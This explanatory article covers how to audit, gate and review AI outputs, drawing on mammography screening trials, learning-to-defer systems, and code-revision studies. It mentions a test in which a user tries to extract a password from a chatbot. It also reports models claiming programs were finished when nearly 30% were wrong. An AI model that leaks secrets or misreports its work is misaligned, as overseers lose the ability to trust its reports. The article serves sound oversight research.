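
A paired audit of the current model can show whether to review its outputs at all. Even if rewriting every output does net harm, reviewing only the riskiest ones may help. Zhang points out that such a gate has to do better than both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a large randomized test of this approach in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In one group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). The software also marked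 suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The final results, covering 105,915 women, appeared in January 2026. The table combines figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) with detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
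|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% fewer readings. The trial met its main aim, which was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The difference (82 cases against 93) could easily be due to chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

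The rise in sensitivity also needs some care, because it might partly come from cancers that would never have caused trouble. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 76 more, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. The same concern applies to the extra cancers that a second reader finds. The trial also can't show how one reader would have done without the software's marks, because it tested the marks and the allocation of readers together.

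A Spanish trial went further and had no human read the low-risk mammograms. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this method with standard double reading in the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's design allowed. The extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that two radiologists read with AI support, since the software passed all the others as normal.

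### Learning when to defer

A risk score shows which cases are dangerous, but not who would judge them best. CoDoC, a system from Google's AI researchers, tries to learn this from past cases. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), it needs only three things for each case: the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy or other follow-up. A few hundred cases are typically enough.

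CoDoC compares the AI's accuracy with the clinicians' at each level of the score. Suppose that among past cases with scores near 0.5, the AI was right 60% of the time and clinicians 80%. CoDoC would send new cases with similar scores to a clinician. If the AI was right 99% of the time on cases with scores below 0.1, and clinicians 97%, CoDoC would let the AI decide new cases in that range. In general, it accepts the AI's decision when the score is very low or very high and defers to a clinician in between.

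Referring cases to clinicians when the AI was unsure would have reduced false positives by 25% on a British set of mammograms, without missing more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two-thirds. All the data came from old records, so no clinician read a case knowing that it had been referred because the AI was unsure.

Later systems differ in what they measure and which readers they can assign. Dutch researchers led by Sarah Verboom had an AI estimate both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, because neural networks are often overconfident. They set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half (RSNA, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). The AI was certain enough to decide 38% of examinations alone, and two radiologists read the rest. This approach led to 23.6 recalls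 and 6.6 cancers found per 1,000, almost the same as the 23.9 and 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds the option of showing the AI's output to the clinician, so the system can let the AI decide, ask a clinician who sees the AI's guidance, or ask one who doesn't. This could be useful where the guidance helps in some cases and misleads in others. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) applies deferral to two models that classify medical text and finds that it improves accuracy whichever model is stronger. Earlier medical systems were often built on the assumption that the expert receiving a deferred case was always the more reliable one.

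Deferring to a person helps only if that person does well on the deferred cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. If that is common, accuracy figures from old records will overstate how well a deferral system can work, and a trial should measure clinicians on deferred cases as they would receive them in practice.

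### Requiring evidence before a change

One way to protect against damage is to allow changes only when there is external evidence of an error, such as a failed test or a conflicting source. The correction rate then can't exceed the share of the model's errors that the evidence exposes. If tests catch 70% of a coding model's bugs, the rule blocks at most 30% of the possible corrections. But if most of the errors come from misreading what the customer wanted, the tests may expose very few, and the rule would then block nearly all useful corrections along with the harmful changes.

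The evidence also has to describe the current output. Gao and colleagues saw models break correct programs after reading outdated test reports, so they propose rules they call a contract. Each report carries a digital fingerprint of the program and tests that produced it. If the fingerprint doesn't match the current program, the system has to rerun the tests, leave the code unchanged or ask for help.

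Applied to the recorded experiments, this rule would have stopped all 34 cases in which the larger model broke a correct program after an outdated report. This result was guaranteed, because every one of those reports had the wrong fingerprint. The same model also broke 35 correct programs after current reports, neutral text or no report. The rule would have left nearly all of those broken, because checking where evidence comes from doesn't stop a model from making needless edits.

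### Limiting the power to rewrite

A reviewer that can reject an answer but not edit it can't introduce its own errors into the text. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests a method of this kind. One model writes an answer, and several copies of a model vote on whether to approve it. If too few approve, the first model starts again without seeing the rejected answer, until an answer passes.

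Because each attempt is independent of the last, the process forms a simple Markov model (one in which the next step doesn't depend on earlier ones), and a formula predicts how many bad answers will get through:

failure rate = *bA* / (*bA* + (1 − *b*)*G*)

Here *b* is the share of answers that are bad before any checking, *A* is the chance that a bad answer gets enough votes, and *G* is the chance that a good one does. A team can estimate all three from a sample of answers, then choose the number of checkers and the approval threshold that meet a target failure rate at the lowest cost.

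Watts and Sokol tried this with six checkers on two tasks. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem, and GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%. Their two ways of estimating the rate had predicted 15.5% and 17.2%. In the other, a user tried to trick a customer service chatbot into revealing a password, and failures fell from 22% to 3.2%, against predictions of 2.2% and 4.2%. Of the 137 replies that the checkers rejected in the second task, only one was acceptable. (The paper says that an answer needed four votes to pass, but its formula gives the reported predictions only with a threshold of three.)

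These are good forecasts, but each task used a single question or attack, and the models were old. The paper also projects that enough checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion. That would require at least one good answer to be more popular with the checkers than every bad one, and 50 or 100 samples are too few to establish that. New attempts also can't help on a question the model always gets wrong.

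The contract in Gao and colleagues' study instead lets the model edit under supervision. The model must keep the program, replace it or ask for help. The system saves the last version that passed its tests, and a new version replaces it only after passing too. An unreadable reply can't overwrite anything. The study compared this guard with a system that accepted every readable edit, using Qwen2.5-7B and equal numbers of correct and faulty programs.

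| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Faulty programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |

At these rates, the guard gives higher accuracy whenever more than 35% of the programs are correct at the start. If 95% are correct, revision would lower accuracy by about 5.4 points without the guard and raise it by 3.4 points with it. This advantage is uncertain because all 13 broken programs came from just three of the 27 tasks. The guard also failed the test the researchers had set in advance. The number of programs that were both correct and accepted as finished fell from 219 to 211 of 270, and the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. In a further test on 24 real software bugs, the models finished too few repairs to show the contract's effect.

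### Rolling back and stopping

A revision loop should stop when another round is likely to spoil more answers than it fixes, which is often early. When Tao and colleagues let models revise up to five times, revisions after the first added almost no new information.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) presents a revision loop with several protections. After each revision, the system gives the answer an error score based on how much five fresh solutions agree, the model's stated confidence, and whether each step of reasoning follows from the one before. If the score gets clearly worse, the system returns to the previous version. If the answer goes back to what it was two rounds earlier, the system picks the version with the best score. It stops when the score levels off or after three rounds, whichever comes first.

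CyberCorrect raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8% on 440 reasoning tasks, most of which contained a planted error. The best rival method reached 73.6%. Without rollback, CyberCorrect reached 77.1%, so rollback seems to add a few points.

The paper also reports that CyberCorrect reduced "overshoot", or harmful correction, by 41% compared with the best rival. But it counts overshoot whenever the system's own error score gets worse, whether or not the answer does. The accuracy figures are a better guide to damage. If the method fixed 68.7% of wrong answers, as reported, and spoiled no right ones, accuracy should have reached 87%. The shortfall implies that it spoiled about 12% of the answers that were right at first. Its break-even accuracy would then be about 85%, so even with rollback and cycle detection, this loop would probably harm a model that was right 95% of the time.

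Tests are a better basis for stopping than a model's assessment of its own work. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the same 900 recorded runs. A rule that stopped as soon as the model reported the program finished accepted nearly every run, and 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests visible to the model, 79.7% of runs were accepted, and only 2.4% of those were wrong. With a separate set of tests hidden from the model, 77.8% were accepted and none were wrong, though with only 30 tasks the true error rate under this last rule could still be as high as 9.5%.

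When no test can score the result, the best safeguard may be to keep every version. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude revise website designs 5 to 15 times, with another copy of the model as critic, and regularly preferred a middle version over the last one.

### Re-testing a reviewer after the model improves

Suppose a company uses one model to answer customers' questions about its policies and a second model to rewrite every answer. Initially, the first model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The second model fixes 120 of the 300 wrong answers and makes 35 of the 700 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 70% to 78.5%. The company then replaces the first model with one that is right 95% of the time.

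At the old rates, review would now lower accuracy by 2.75 points. But the new model makes different errors, so the company runs a new paired audit on 1,000 of its answers. It keeps the answer format constant, because otherwise it might mistake tidier formatting for correction, a problem Chen and colleagues found in their experiments. The reviewer corrects 12 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 38 of the 950 right ones. Accuracy falls by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.0, which is enough for the company to stop the automatic rewriting.

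The company keeps the second model as a reviewer, but gives it the policy documents and asks it only to flag answers that contradict them. The model flags 30 of the wrong answers and 19 of the right ones. The company saves the originals of those 49 answers and tries two ways of handling them. In one, the second model rewrites them. In the other, an employee compares each answer with the policy and decides whether to change it. The whole example is invented, including the results.

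| Design | Wrong answers fixed (of 50) | Right answers spoiled (of 950) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Model rewrites every answer | 12 | 38 | 92.4% |
| Model rewrites flagged answers | 10 | 4 | 95.6% |
| Employee decides on flagged answers | 20 | 1 | 96.9% |

Rewriting only the flagged answers might be no better than leaving them alone, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.3. The employee's gain is clearer (1.0 to 2.8 points), and the employee reads 49 answers instead of 1,000. The company should confirm the result on new answers, because the design that scores best of several on one sample usually looks better than it is. If the company still uses the old model for some customers, the original reviewer may be worth keeping for them.

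An Anthropic engineer building applications with Claude had a separate agent test each one by clicking through it like a user. The agent caught significant problems throughout the work when the model was Claude Opus 4.5. After the move to Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary on tasks the newer model handled reliably but still helped on the hardest parts. The engineer replaced the review of every stage with a single review at the end. They simplified the system by removing one component at a time, because an earlier attempt to simplify everything at once had failed and made it hard to tell which components mattered. These findings rest on one person's judgment, without measured correction or damage rates.

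The tool that decides what to review can change too. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version was better overall, giving the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, 58 of those cancers would have gained a second reader after the update, but 11 would have lost one. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 would have gained a second reader and 24 lost one.

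A tool may also need adjusting when it moves to a new place. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients, they had to reset its threshold because the incoming cases differed from the earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Rare but grave failures

The main objection to reviewing strong models less is that an audit of average accuracy is a poor way to measure the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one answer in 10,000 would seriously hurt someone. An audit of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer. Even if the audit finds none, the true rate could be as high as three in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without a failure. A reviewer that lowers average accuracy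 might still be worth having if it stops the harmful answers.

Selective review can also miss the cases that most need a second look. In the Dutch test, the AI would have confidently passed one mammogram that showed an early cancer, ductal carcinoma in situ. The first radiologist had also passed it, but the second had not.

The objection is also about accountability. If a radiologist reads every mammogram, a patient knows that a qualified person looked at hers. In the Dutch system, the AI alone would have made the decision for 19% of the women recalled. Verboom says most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests radiologists might also review the AI's recalls. But requiring human approval can give false comfort. Toro-Tobon argues that doctors who are also caring for patients may not reliably catch a system's errors.

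One approach is to check every output for signs of serious error but allow changes to only a few. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study, GEMINI, that worked this way. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled disagreements. The AI also read every mammogram. If it favored recalling a woman whom the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed the area it had marked and decided whether to recall her. The AI could not order a recall itself or cancel one. The second limit makes sense if a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

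A language model could have a similar arrangement. A checker would read every output and could hold back anything that looked dangerous, but the text would be changed only if it failed a test or a person decided to change it. This would avoid most of the damage from needless rewriting.

Checking every output and rewriting only some would still depend on the checker recognizing failures that are, by definition, rare. Tests with planted errors may overestimate that ability, and a checker similar to the first model may miss the same errors. None of the language model experiments described here compared the effects of this approach and of rewriting every output on serious harms.

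False alarms are another problem. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a checker that catches 90% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will raise about 111 false alarms for each real one. As with computer-aided detection, people may then dismiss real alarms too, or look less carefully at outputs without a flag.

Having a person check every output doesn't settle who is responsible for one that nobody flagged. A hospital could make a named doctor responsible for choosing the thresholds, commissioning the audits and stopping the system if an audit goes badly. That doctor would have more control over the results than one who has to approve hundreds of letters a day, but patients and courts might not accept them as a substitute for someone who had read the letter.
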